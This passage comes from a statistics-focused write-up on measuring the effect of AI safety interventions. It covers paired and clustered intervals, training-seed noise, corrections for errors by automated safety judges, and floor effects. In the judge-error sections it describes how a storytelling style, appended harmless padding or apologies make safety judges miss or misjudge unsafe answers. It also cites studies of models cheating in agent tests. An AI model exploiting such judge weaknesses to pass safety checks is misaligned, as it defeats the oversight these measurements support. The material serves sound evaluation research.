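| 120 | 20 | 20 points (15.7 to 24.3) | 0.75 (0.70 to 0.80) |
| 100 | 0 | 20 points (16.5 to 23.5) | 0.75 (0.71 to 0.79) |

The first row is what we'd expect if a model's answer to a case before the intervention didn't help predict its answer afterwards, so pairing doesn't narrow the interval. In the last row, the intervention makes some unsafe answers safe and no safe answers unsafe. A team with independent arms would need two and a half times as many cases to get an interval that narrow. Readers can't calculate the paired interval from the two unsafe rates alone, so the team should also publish b and c.

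Prediction noise limits the gain from pairing, because the verdict on a case can change by chance. Collecting several answers per case and averaging them reduces this noise. Wang estimates that on HumanEval, a coding test with 164 problems, two typical models that solve about half the problems must differ by 11 points to be distinguishable without pairing or averaging. Either pairing or averaging over many answers lowers this to 8 points, and the two together lower it to between 2 and 4. Wang's data all come from tests that score whether answers are correct, so the gain on safety tests could be larger or smaller.

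### Related cases

The formulas so far assume that the cases are independent, but safety test sets often contain many variants of a few requests. For example, one set used in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) combines 300 harmful requests with 91 templates to make 1,212 jailbreak prompts. A model that refuses one version of a request is more likely to refuse the others, so a tenth version adds less information than a new request would.

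Miller's remedy is the *clustered standard error*. For every pair of cases in the same group, the team multiplies their deviations from the overall average and adds the products to the variance. When related cases tend to be unsafe together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. In Miller's tests of Anthropic models, this correction tripled the standard error on DROP, which asks many questions about each passage, but raised it by only 10% on another reading test. For a paired comparison, the team applies the same calculation to the differences.

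A simpler approximation multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of cases per group and ρ is the correlation between cases in the same group. Suppose model A's 500 cases were 50 requests in ten wordings each, with a correlation of 0.5. The variance would be 5.5 times as large, and the 500 cases would be equivalent to about 91 independent ones. With independent arms, the interval for A's risk ratio would widen from 0.69–0.82 to 0.62–0.91.

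Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, found that scores on 100 maths problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, but 9.2 points when the problems were ten variants of each of ten templates. Grouping mattered much less for coding tasks from the same software project, where the correlation was only about 0.04.

Clustered methods need a reasonable number of groups. Qiu tested a common one, which resamples whole groups from the test set. Its 95% intervals contained the true score 85% of the time with ten maths templates and 53% of the time with two software projects. Intervals based on a correlation from earlier results contained it 93% to 98% of the time. Such intervals could be useful for tests of agents, which often have few scenarios, such as the 25 behind Gray Swan's cheating rates.

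Several answers to the same case also form a group. If the model that resists crude attacks far better than subtle ones answered each of 50 attacks ten times, treating the 500 answers as independent would give a standard error of 2.2 points instead of the correct 5.2.

### Small counts

The 95% intervals above rely on the *central limit theorem*, which says that the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue against using it for language-model tests with fewer than a few hundred cases. In their simulations with 100 cases, intervals that should have contained the true rate 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time. The error was larger in smaller samples and also affected paired and clustered comparisons.

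The standard formula fails most obviously when a model misbehaves in none of its runs. If a model in *Every Model Cheats* cheated in none of its 23 runs under one prompt, the formula would give an interval from 0% to 0%, which implies certainty that the model never cheats. The Wilson interval, which Bowyer and colleagues recommend for single rates, would run from 0% to 14%.

The team prefers a Bayesian method for comparisons. They first treat every possible unsafe rate as equally likely, then update this with the data. With u unsafe and s safe answers, the updated distribution of the rate is Beta(1 + u, 1 + s). They draw many pairs of rates from these distributions, one from before the intervention and one from after, and calculate the risk ratio or difference for each pair. The pairs also give the probability that the intervention helped, which is about 90% for model D with independent arms.

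The starting assumption somewhat affects the results for very safe models. If none of a model's 23 answers is unsafe, the assumption leads to an average estimate of 4%. Bowyer and colleagues tested the method on data that did not match the assumption and found that its intervals generally performed at least as well as the standard ones. They agree that the standard formulas work with thousands of cases.

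A test can have many cases and still have too few unsafe answers for the bell-curve approximation to be reliable. Suppose Model D's two arms had used the same 500 cases, and the intervention turned five unsafe answers into safe ones, with no changes the other way. The usual paired formula gives a confidence interval of 0.27 to 0.93 for the risk ratio, so the improvement looks statistically significant. But if the intervention did nothing and each of the five changes was equally likely to go either way, all five would go in the same direction one time in 16. The p-value is therefore 0.06, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

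### How often verdicts flip between answers

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured prediction noise on four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered 876 harmful requests 20 times, at four temperatures with five seeds each, and a judge labelled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. For 18% to 28% of the requests, depending on the model, the 20 answers did not all get the same label.

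Part of this instability comes from the labels. On average across the models, 25% of requests had mixed verdicts with three labels, 18% when Larsen counted partial compliance as unsafe, and 11% when Larsen counted it as safe. The judge also sometimes gave different labels to identical answers. When only the seed varied, raising the temperature from zero to one increased the share of requests with mixed verdicts from 5% to 12% up to 13% to 24%.

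Larsen concludes that a single answer per request is not enough for a reliable safety assessment. This is fair when judging one particular request. On Llama 3.1 8B at temperature one, a single answer matched the majority label 90% of the time. But changes in label between samples matter less for an unsafe rate, because many of them cancel out. If 50 of 500 cases were equally likely to be labeled safe or unsafe and each of the rest always got the same label, the standard error from sampling would be only 0.7 percentage points.

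This noise is negligible for a change as large as model A's. But if D's ten unsafe answers at baseline came from 20 cases that each had a 50% chance of an unsafe answer, the difference between two runs with no intervention would have a standard deviation of about three answers, compared with the observed fall of five.

### How much training runs differ

In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned (further trained) a small Llama model and a small Mistral model on two harmless datasets, using five seeds for each combination. They then tested the resulting models on 440 unsafe requests. In the most extreme case, five Llama models that differed only in their seed, each trained for four passes through the data, complied with 73% to 82% of the requests.

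The models sampled their answers at a temperature of 0.7, so this range includes prediction noise. If every answer were an independent draw with the same chance of compliance, five identical models would typically span about 4.6 points. But some requests are more predictable than others, so sampling alone would typically produce a narrower range. Training seeds therefore probably explain much of the nine-point range. That range is the largest that Fraser and colleagues found, so it likely overstates the typical spread. Fine-tuning made the models substantially less safe in every combination, so the direction of the effect was more stable than its size.

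Chang and colleagues ran a much larger experiment that separates two stages of training. They took models with one billion parameters that other researchers had pretrained on 25 datasets, with three seeds per dataset. They then gave each model the same safety training twice, with a different seed each time, which produced 150 models. They collected 20 answers from each of these models to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts.

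The pretraining dataset accounted for 49% of the variance in the models' unsafe rates. Randomness in training accounted for the rest, with 32% from the pretraining run and 19% from the seed of the later safety training. These shares are imprecise, and the interval for the dataset's share runs from 12% to 70%. When Chang and colleagues compared two datasets using one model from each, the order was the reverse of the one given by the full set of models in 23.4% of comparisons. A single model's unsafe rate had a standard error of 3.44 points as an estimate of its dataset's average. Averaging over three pretraining runs reduced this to 1.99 points.

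These numbers imply that when only the seed of the safety training changes, a model's unsafe rate varies with a standard deviation of about two points. Suppose the intervention in the five-model example were a training method with this much seed noise, applied once to each model. With independent arms, the interval for A's absolute reduction would widen from 14.5–25.5 points to about 13–27, and the interval for C's from 2.9–9.1 to about 1–11. Even with unlimited test cases, both intervals would extend almost four points either way. Averaging over four training runs per model would halve that remaining margin. The two-point figure can't be right for D, whose rate is only 1% or 2%, so the team would have to measure seed noise separately for very safe models.

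Models from different pretraining runs also differed more in which prompts they failed on. When two copies of the same pretrained model were given safety training with different seeds, their unsafe rates on each prompt had a correlation of 0.98. The correlation was 0.81 for models from different pretraining runs on the same data. Pairing cases should therefore reduce noise more when both arms start from the same pretrained model.

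Evidence from outside safety also suggests that error bars should include training noise. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated the same fine-tuning with new seeds and turned off random sampling in the test, so any spread had to come from training. The training variance was roughly twice as large as the error bar usually quoted. Wang compared models that differed only in training seed and found more significant differences than chance would produce on one question-answering test, but fewer than chance on another. A team therefore can't assume that a figure from someone else's test applies to its own.

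Many studies still train each model only once because retraining is expensive. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) gives this reason for relying mostly on single models, and notes that running more test episodes is relatively cheap. As a check, the study repeated the final fine-tuning several times from the same parent model. This is a useful compromise, but it doesn't measure noise from the earlier stages, and in Chang and colleagues' experiment the earlier stage contributed more of the noise.

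Prompts and output filters don't change the weights, so a team can measure their effect on a released model without retraining. But training noise matters if the team claims that a prompt works on models trained in a certain way, because the released model is one of many that the same training could have produced.

### One training run on each of ten models

A team that can do ten training runs might apply its method once to each of ten models. The variance of the measured reductions across models would then be the sum of the variances from sampling noise, seed noise and *heterogeneity*, which is real variation in how well the method works.

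Suppose the ten reductions have a standard deviation of 5 points, and each has a standard error of 2 points from the choice of cases and sampling of answers. Subtracting the variances leaves 25 − 4 = 21, or a standard deviation of about 4.6 points. The team can't tell from these data how much of that remaining spread is heterogeneity and how much is seed noise. If it is all heterogeneity, the method suits some models better than others, and developers should test it on each new model. If it is all seed noise, the method works equally well on every model but its results vary between training runs, and a developer who gets a poor result should train again. More test cases would not help the team separate the two, because they reduce only the 2-point standard error.

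Fraser and colleagues ask reviewers to consider the trade-off between single runs on five models and five runs on one model. A team estimating the average effect across models should spread its runs over as many models as possible. If the remaining variance of 21 is half heterogeneity and half seed noise, the average has a standard error of 1.4 points with one run on each of ten models, 1.8 with two runs on each of five, and 3.4 with ten runs on one. But any claim that the method works better on one model than on another requires repeated runs.

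A team could compromise by repeating the training on a few models and assuming that seed noise is similar for the rest. Three runs on each of three models would give only a rough estimate, with the true standard deviation between 0.6 and 2.2 times the measured one. Two runs on each of ten models would narrow this to between 0.7 and 1.8 times. The second design takes 20 training runs instead of nine, but it doesn't depend on a few models being typical. In Fraser and colleagues' experiments, the spread between seeds varied with the model, the dataset and the length of training.

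## Correcting for errors by the automated judge

More test cases and more training runs make an estimated unsafe rate more precise, but they don't correct the judge's mistakes. A judge that wrongly flags 5% of safe answers will do so whether the test has 500 cases or 50,000. How much these mistakes distort a reported safety gain depends on the model's baseline and on how the team expresses the gain.

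### How judge errors change each measure

Suppose a judge flags a share t of truly unsafe answers (its true-positive rate) and a share f of truly safe ones (its false-positive rate). If a model's true unsafe rate is p, the judge correctly flags tp of all answers and wrongly flags f(1 − p). The observed rate is the sum:

observed rate = tp + f(1 − p) = f + (t − f)p

If the judge has a true-positive rate t and a false-positive rate f, a model that never misbehaves scores f, and one that always misbehaves scores t. As Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, the observed rate is too high when the true rate is below f/(1 − t + f) and too low when it is above. For a judge with t = 0.90 and f = 0.05, the two kinds of error cancel out at a true rate of 33%.

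Applying this judge to the five-model example gives the following results, with the true values in brackets.

| Model | True rates | Observed rates | Absolute reduction | Relative reduction | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% → 60% | 73.0% → 56.0% | 17 points (20) | 23% (25%) | 0.47 (0.375) |
| B | 40% → 20% | 39.0% → 22.0% | 17 points (20) | 44% (50%) | 0.44 (0.375) |
| C | 10% → 4% | 13.5% → 8.4% | 5.1 points (6) | 38% (60%) | 0.59 (0.375) |
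| D | 2% → 1% | 6.7% → 5.9% | 0.85 points (1) | 13% (50%) | 0.87 (0.495) |
| E | 1% → 2% | 5.9% → 6.7% | −0.85 points (−1) | −15% (−100%) | 1.16 (2.02) |

When the judge makes the same errors before and after the intervention, f cancels out of the difference between the two rates. Every absolute reduction then shrinks by the same factor, t − f, which is 0.85 here. The relative reduction shrinks by a factor that depends on the baseline p₀:

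observed relative reduction = true relative reduction × (t − f)p₀ / [f + (t − f)p₀]

The factor is 0.93 for A, 0.63 for C and 0.25 for D. Model D gives 10 unsafe answers and 490 safe ones at baseline. On average, the judge flags 9 of the unsafe answers and 24.5 of the safe ones, so almost three quarters of its flags are wrong. The intervention halves the number of unsafe answers but barely changes the number of false flags.

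These errors can make an intervention appear to work differently on different models. The intervention halves the unsafe rates of both B and D, but the observed reductions are 44% and 13%. Across the five models, the errors lower the median relative reduction from 50% to 23%. They raise the mean from 17% to 21% because they mask most of the increase in E's unsafe rate.

Missed cases alone would not distort the relative reduction. If f is zero, the factor is 1 whatever the value of t, so a judge that catches only half of the unsafe answers would still show that D's rate had halved. But even a false-positive rate of 1% would reduce D's apparent improvement from 50% to 32%. A team that reports relative reductions for very safe models should therefore worry more about false positives than about missed cases.

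### When the errors differ between arms

The cancellation fails if t or f changes between the two arms of the test, and equal overall accuracy doesn't rule this out. In the earlier example from Chouldechova and colleagues, the true rate is 50% for both systems and the judge is 80% accurate on each, yet it scores them 46% and 60%. These figures imply a true-positive rate of 0.76 and a false-positive rate of 0.16 on the first system, and 0.90 and 0.30 on the second, so the judge misses more unsafe answers from the first and wrongly flags more safe answers from the second.

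An intervention can have the same effect if it changes how a model writes, because this can change one of the judge's error rates even when the model's behaviour stays the same.

| Change in the judge's errors | Observed rate, model A (true rate 80%) | Observed rate, model D (true rate 2%) |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate falls from 5% to 3% | 73.0% → 72.6% | 6.7% → 4.7% |
| True-positive rate falls from 90% to 70% | 73.0% → 57.0% | 6.7% → 6.3% |

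The first change looks like a 29% relative reduction for D, and the second looks like a 22% relative reduction for A. A change in the judge's errors can also hide a real gain. If the false-positive rate rose from 5% to 6%, D's true fall from 2% to 1% would appear as a rise from 6.7% to 6.8%. The false-positive rate might rise if the model began explaining why requests were dangerous and the judge wrongly flagged those explanations because of their vocabulary.

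Chouldechova and colleagues collect signs that judges treat some kinds of answer differently. Two judges often mistook a type of safe answer from Claude 2.1 for harmful compliance, but they rarely made this mistake with other models. Another study found that attack success rates fell as the tested model's answers got longer, possibly because judges make different mistakes on long answers. Attacks that add strings of nonsense to a prompt may also produce meaningless answers that judges count as successes.

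### Evidence on safety judges

Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, tested how style affects safety judges. They took 100 answers that people had labelled, half unsafe and half safe, and had a language model rewrite them as bullet points, news or stories. A person who labelled the rewrites without seeing the original labels agreed with those labels at least 99% of the time. The researchers then ran four safety judges on each version.

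Bullet points barely changed the judge's error rates, but a storytelling style changed them a lot. The last two columns below, calculated from the published error rates, show what would happen if an intervention made a model answer in a storytelling style without making it any safer.

| Judge | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Observed rate if the true rate stays at 80% | Observed rate if the true rate stays at 2% |
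|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 88% → 64% | 22% → 14% | 75% → 54% | 23% → 15% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% → 30% | 10% → 4% | 42% → 25% | 11% → 5% |
| LLaMA Guard 3 | 96% → 98% | 12% → 18% | 79% → 82% | 14% → 20% |
| WildGuard | 98% → 88% | 12% → 6% | 81% → 72% | 14% → 8% |

With the HarmBench judge, the change of style would look like a 21-point safety gain for a very unsafe model, slightly more than model A's real gain. WildGuard and LLaMA Guard are the most accurate judges on the original answers, at 93% and 92%, but for the very safe model one would show a large improvement and the other a large deterioration. Each percentage in the middle columns comes from only 50 answers, so LLaMA Guard's higher false-positive rate reflects just three extra mistakes. The HarmBench judge's drop in true positives reflects 12 answers, which is harder to attribute to chance.

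Eiras and colleagues also tried appending a long, harmless passage to the answers, and WildGuard then missed every unsafe one. They intended this as an attack on the judge, but training that taught a model to pad its answers could have a similar effect by accident.

Apologies are a more likely side effect of safety training. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested 11 language models as judges of which of two answers is safer, using 2,303 pairs of answers to safety-related prompts. In one test, the judge compared an answer with a copy that began with an apology and a refusal but then gave the same content, so the correct verdict was a tie. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the apologetic copy almost every time, while Command R tended to prefer the original. A more realistic test compared two models' answers after adding the apology to all of one model's. This moved that model's win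 rate by up to 15 percentage points, far less than the near-total preference in the first test but enough to change many comparisons. These judges date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may be less easily misled. A judge's agreement with human labels did not reliably predict its resistance to such superficial features, so a team would have to test for both.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports the most negative findings on automated judges. It compared four safety judges with human labels on the output of five attacks on four open models. When half the answers were harmful, the judges were often close to 50% accurate. The HarmBench judge, for example, was right on 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers to unmodified harmful requests and on 58% of Gemma 27B's.

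These figures describe the judges' accuracy only on answers that another automated judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful. People labelled 6,642 of those answers and considered only 1,437 harmful. Labelling only flagged answers saved labour, but it left out the plain refusals that judges handle easily. A judge that guessed at random on the trickiest 5% of safe answers and got the rest right would have a false-positive rate of 2.5% on all safe answers, but 50% on the tricky ones. The tricky answers still matter most for a model like D, because they produce most of its flags.

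The study corrects for judge errors by multiplying an attack's success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that are truly harmful. In one comparison, this correction moved Best-of-N, an attack that tries many random variations of a prompt, from the highest success rate to the lowest. The correction accounts for false flags but not for harmful answers that the judge missed, so it can understate the success rate of attacks whose successes are hard to detect.

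Using several judges only partly solves the problem, because their mistakes overlap. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, one judge was right in only 17% of the cases that the other three all got wrong. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that panels of carefully chosen judges were more robust than single judges but still sensitive to superficial features.

### The Rogan-Gladen correction

If a team knows the judge's error rates, it can run the formula for the observed rate backwards. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test, and Lee and colleagues adapt it to language-model judges. It has four steps:

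1. Run the judge on all n test answers to get the observed rate.
2. Have people label a *calibration set*, which contains m₁ truly unsafe answers and m₀ truly safe ones, and run the judge on the same answers.
3. Estimate t as the share of the unsafe answers that the judge flagged, and f as the share of the safe ones.
4. Calculate the true rate as (observed rate − f)/(t − f).

For model D's baseline, this gives (0.067 − 0.05)/0.85 = 0.02, the correct answer. The correction has a price in precision. If q is the observed rate and p the corrected one, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

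[q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)² × f(1 − f)/m₀ + p² × t(1 − t)/m₁] / (t − f)²

The first term comes from sampling noise in the test, and the other two from uncertainty about f and t. Dividing by (t − f)² makes all three larger. In simulations with a true-positive rate of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.3, Lee and colleagues found that corrected 95% intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time. Intervals around the uncorrected rate almost never did, except at a few true rates where the judge's false positives and false negatives canceled out.

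Suppose the team labels 200 unsafe and 200 safe answers, and the judge's error rates are the same in both arms. With independent arms, the interval for A's absolute reduction is 13 to 27 points, compared with 14.5 to 25.5 for a perfect judge. D's interval is −2.5 to 4.5 points instead of −0.5 to 2.5. Larger calibration sets would barely narrow D's interval, because the extra width comes mainly from random variation in the number of false flags, which only more test cases can reduce.

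D's relative reduction is much harder to recover, because it is sensitive to small changes in f. With observed rates of 6.7% and 5.85%, the corrected relative reduction is 31% if the estimate of f is 4%, 50% if it is 5%, and 71% if it is 5.5%. At 6%, the corrected rate with the intervention is below zero. Even with 1,900 safe answers in the calibration set, the 95% interval for f would extend about one percentage point either way.

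For very safe models, having people check every flagged answer is better. D has only about 63 flags across both arms. If reviewers remove the false ones, the expected counts are 9 before the intervention and 4.5 after it, which is the correct 50% reduction. This works even though the judge missed some unsafe answers, if it missed the same share in both arms. But the reviewers have to be very accurate. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports 95% agreement on whether answers were harmful in a manual review of 90 labelling assignments. Wrongly confirming even a tenth of D's false flags would add two or three cases to each count.

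Human labels can also be more useful on their own than as a calibration set. For D's baseline, estimating the rate directly from a random sample of human-labelled answers gives less than a third of the variance that the same number of labels would give through the Rogan-Gladen correction, even if the judge scored unlimited answers. For A, the correction has the lower variance, by about 30%. Lee and colleagues tested seven language-model judges on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, and none was accurate enough for the correction to beat human labels alone. For the correction to do so at a true rate of 50%, a judge would have to be right about 85% of the time on each kind of answer.

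The correction cannot work when the automated check detects no defects. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes a company's ordering agent whose automated check passed all 100 conversations in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. No formula can recover the true defect rate from a check that would report zero whatever that rate was.

### Prediction-powered estimates

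*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) corrects the judge's rate without estimating t or f. People label a random sample of the answers from the test itself, and the team measures the difference between the human and judge rates on that sample. Suppose the judge flags 73% of all of A's baseline answers as unsafe. In a sample of 100, it flags 74, while people flag 81. The team adds the seven-point difference to 73% and reports 80%.

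A refined version, PPI++, starts from the human rate and uses the judge to adjust it:

estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate on the other answers − judge's rate in the sample)

The team chooses λ to minimise the variance. Setting λ = 1 gives ordinary PPI. If the judge is nearly useless, the best λ is close to zero and the estimate relies on the human labels. The Rogan-Gladen correction lacks this safeguard because it divides by t − f, which is close to zero when the judge is nearly useless.

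Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that PPI has a lower variance than Rogan-Gladen in large samples unless the judge is perfect, and that PPI++ has the lowest variance achievable from the same labels. They also compared the methods on human votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, using 10% of the votes as labels. The 90% intervals averaged 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++, 35 to 44 with PPI, and 76 to 96 with Rogan-Gladen. This was a severe test because the judges were weak and each pair of models had only 40 to 50 labels. By the standard formula, those labels alone would give an interval about 24 to 26 points wide, so the judges seem to have added little or no precision.

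When labels are scarce, a team can also estimate the true rate and the judge's error rates together, restricting the error rates to a range that the labelled answers make plausible. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) accept some bias from this restriction to reduce variance. The method cut mean squared error by at most about 9% relative to comparable methods, and a version that let the error rates vary with the judge's confidence cut it by up to about 30%.

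PPI's main drawback is that its correction applies only to the model and arm the labelled sample came from. The judge's rate for B's baseline answers is 39% and the true rate is 40%, so PPI would add one point. Adding the same point to D's observed 6.7% would give 7.7%, but the true rate is 2%. Rogan-Gladen would give 2%, because t and f can stay the same when the true rate changes. Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan-Gladen for this reason. The five-model example needs ten labelled samples with PPI but might need only one with Rogan-Gladen.

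### When one calibration set can serve several models

One set is enough if the judge makes the same errors on every model's answers in both arms. If its errors differ, the effect on the results depends on where they differ and what the team wants to report.

Suppose the team uses f = 5% and t = 90% for every model, but the judge's false-positive rate on D's answers is really 4% in both arms. The corrected absolute reduction for D is still right, at 1.0 points, because the error in f cancels out. But the corrected rates are 0.8% and −0.2%, so the relative reduction is meaningless. An error in t − f affects the absolute reduction more, but only by scaling it. If the true value of t − f for a model is 0.75 rather than 0.85, the team will understate that model's absolute reduction by 12%.

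Differences in the judge's error rates between arms do not cancel. If the intervention changes the false-positive rate by one point, the corrected absolute reduction for a very safe model is wrong by about 1/(t − f) points, which is 1.2 points when t − f is 0.85 and 10 points when it is 0.1. A team reporting absolute reductions can therefore use one calibration set for several models only if it has checked that the judge's error rates are the same in both arms.

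*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that assuming shared calibration without checking it can give a worse estimate than making no correction. The study compared the accuracy of two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on exam questions with known answers. The two models play the same role as the two arms of a safety test. On biology questions, Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen. The uncorrected comparison put Gemma 13 points behind, while Rogan-Gladen with shared calibration put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points behind. The assumption failed because the judge, Mistral Large, had a t − f of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's.

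PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at 15 points, and its interval excluded the true difference. Separate Rogan-Gladen corrections gave an interval more than 100 points wide. No method can make the comparison reliable when the judge is this poor.

Fiedler recommends estimating t − f for each model and reporting the difference between models with its interval. A difference clearly above or below zero rules out shared calibration, but an interval that includes zero does not prove that sharing is safe. On maths questions, the intervals for this difference included zero and the two models were almost equally accurate. Yet shared calibration put Gemma 9 points behind with one judge and 6 with another, and the intervals for both gaps excluded zero. These judges marked exam answers rather than labelling unsafe behaviour, so the errors may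 differ in size on safety tests.

Such checks reduce the number of labels that sharing saves, because the team has to label some answers from every model anyway. The team can still save labels later if it keeps using the same judge, models and intervention.

### Validating the comparison

A measured safety gain depends on how the judge's errors differ between the two arms, but researchers often justify a judge with one overall score. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) proposes checking the difference in errors directly. Crayton asked six models about films, cities and scientists that do not exist. Some follow-up prompts neutrally asked the model to reconsider, while others pressed it for an answer. An automatic scorer labelled whether each answer made an unsupported claim, using fixed rules and, for unclear cases, a language-model judge.

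The scorer achieved an F1 score of 0.916 on a balanced sample of 288 answers. (F1 combines precision and the true-positive rate, with a maximum of 1.) However, its false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% under one prompt (one mistake in 38 answers) to 33.3% under another (seven in 21). A statistical test did not rule out equal rates across all six prompts.

Stronger evidence came from 300 matched cases, in which the same model answered the same question under several prompts. Two other language models relabelled every answer, and Crayton used one of them as the main reference.

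| Comparison of prompts | Change according to the scorer | Change according to the reference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Expressing certainty, against neutral | +9.3 points | +2.3 points (−3.2 to 7.8) |
| Insisting that the thing exists, against neutral | +11.3 points | +7.0 points (2.1 to 11.8) |
| Insisting that it exists, against telling the model to assume so | −16.3 points | −16.7 points (−22.3 to −11.1) |

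The same scorer was accurate for the third comparison but overstated the first by 7.0 points (interval 1.3 to 12.8). Readers could not have told from its overall F1 score which comparison to trust. Language models produced the reference labels, so the labels may share some of the scorer's mistakes. The two reference models disagreed on 4.75% of labels, and changing seven of the 600 labels would erase the 2.3-point effect.

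Crayton also tried a separate Rogan-Gladen correction for each prompt in the second comparison. This lowered the estimate from 11.3 points to 3.2, with an interval from −14.6 to 19.7. The correction was too imprecise to use with only 48 calibration answers per prompt, but relabelling the matched cases gave a clear result.

The judge's measured accuracy also depends on which answers a team relabels. In a sample that deliberately included many difficult cases, 67% of the scorer's flags under the neutral prompt were correct, compared with 96% in the balanced sample. Difficult cases help reveal how a judge fails, but a team needs a random or balanced sample to estimate how much those failures affect its results.

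A team testing a safety intervention could follow the same procedure. It would draw a random set of cases and have people label each model's answers from both arms without knowing which arm they came from. It would then compare the change in the human labels with the change in the judge's labels on those cases. Using 100 cases for each of the five models would require 1,000 labels, counting both arms. That would expose a large distortion in A or B, but D would have only one or two unsafe answers per arm, so the team would also need to check every answer from D that the judge flagged. Proving that the judge's error rates are equal in both arms takes far more work. Crayton calculates that detecting a difference between false-positive rates of 20% and 30% takes about 292 truly safe answers in each arm.

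## Handling models near zero or near the maximum

Even with a perfect judge, a safety gain would be hard to measure in models D and E, because they misbehave so rarely that few test cases can show one. Researchers call the region near 0% a *floor* and that near 100% a *ceiling*. A model's *headroom* is how far its unsafe rate can still fall, which is 80 percentage points for model A and two for model D.

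### No room to improve, or a test that is too easy

A rate near 0% may mean that a model almost never misbehaves, or only that the test cases are too weak to provoke misbehaviour. A judge's false positives can hide either case by raising the measured rate well above zero. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, provide data that distinguish the two cases. They translated 200 harmful English requests into dozens of languages and made localised versions that mention groups or events from the relevant culture. They also placed localised requests inside jailbreak templates.

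| Model | English | Translated | Localised | Localised, with jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.0% | 13.7% | 11.9% | 16.6% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 0.0% | 1.9% | 1.8% | 24.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.0% | 5.3% | 2.6% | 10.3% |

Olmo and Apertus look slightly safer than Qwen on the English requests, but Olmo fails once the requests are in other languages, and Apertus fails mainly when they come with a jailbreak. A team that tested an intervention on the English requests alone would find no gain for either model and might wrongly conclude that they had no room to improve. Qwen stays at or below 0.5% throughout, so it probably has little room to improve on requests of this kind, although a different attack might still work.

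Scores at the maximum are ambiguous in the same way. A model may comply with every attack because it has no safeguards, or because the attacks are so strong that they hide a real improvement. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (Wang, Yu and Zhang, 2026) gives an example from tests of ability. A Claude Opus model and a Qwen Plus model scored 91.3% and 90.4% on a set of science questions, but differed by over 20% on a harder set.

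### What a model at 1% can add to an average

Model E has a baseline of 1%, so its absolute reduction can be at most one point, which would add 0.2 points to an average over five models. The intervention doubled E's unsafe answers. If it had removed them all, the mean absolute reduction would be 9.6 points instead of 9.2. Increases are much less limited, since E's rate could rise by up to 99 points.

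E's relative reduction, by contrast, is too sensitive to small changes. E's baseline is five unsafe answers in 500, so each unsafe answer in the second test changes the relative reduction by 20 percentage points. Ten unsafe answers give −100%, five give 0% and none gives 100%. If E gave no unsafe answers instead of ten, the mean relative reduction across the five models would rise from 17% to 57%.

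Chance alone can cause large relative changes. Suppose the first test finds five unsafe answers and the intervention does nothing, so the true rate stays at 1%. About half the time, the second test will show a relative change of at least 40%, up or down.

### When a count is zero

If model E had given no unsafe answers with the intervention, its risk ratio would be zero. Zero has no logarithm, so the team couldn't calculate the usual confidence interval. The geometric mean over the five models would also be zero, regardless of the other four ratios. If E's baseline count were zero, its risk ratio would be undefined.

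A common fix is the *continuity correction*, which adds a small number, usually 0.5, to each count of unsafe and safe answers. A fall from five unsafe answers to none becomes a fall from 5.5 to 0.5, which gives a risk ratio of 0.09 and a 95% interval from 0.005 to 1.64. The result depends on the number added. With 0.1, the risk ratio would be 0.02. If the team corrected only E's counts, the geometric mean of the five risk ratios would give a reduction of 63% with 0.5 and 73% with 0.1.

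The correction can even create an apparent effect when there are no events. If a model gave no unsafe answers in 500 cases before the intervention and none in 250 cases after it, adding 0.5 to each count would produce a risk ratio of 2.

*Exact methods* need no correction because they use the probabilities of the possible counts directly. Suppose both arms have 500 cases and the true risk ratio is r. Each unsafe answer then comes from the intervention arm with probability of about r/(1 + r). If r were 1.09, all five unsafe answers would come from the other arm only 2.5% of the time, so the exact 95% interval runs from 0 to 1.09. Like the corrected interval, it includes 1 (no effect), but it rules out large increases in risk.

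Holling, Jansen and colleagues (2022), in *Estimation of Effect Heterogeneity in Rare Events Meta-Analysis*, warn that the bias from continuity corrections is unclear, and recommend modelling the counts of all studies together. Applied to AI models, their equation for model i is:

log(expected unsafe answers) = log(number of cases) + αᵢ + β × (1 with the intervention, 0 without)

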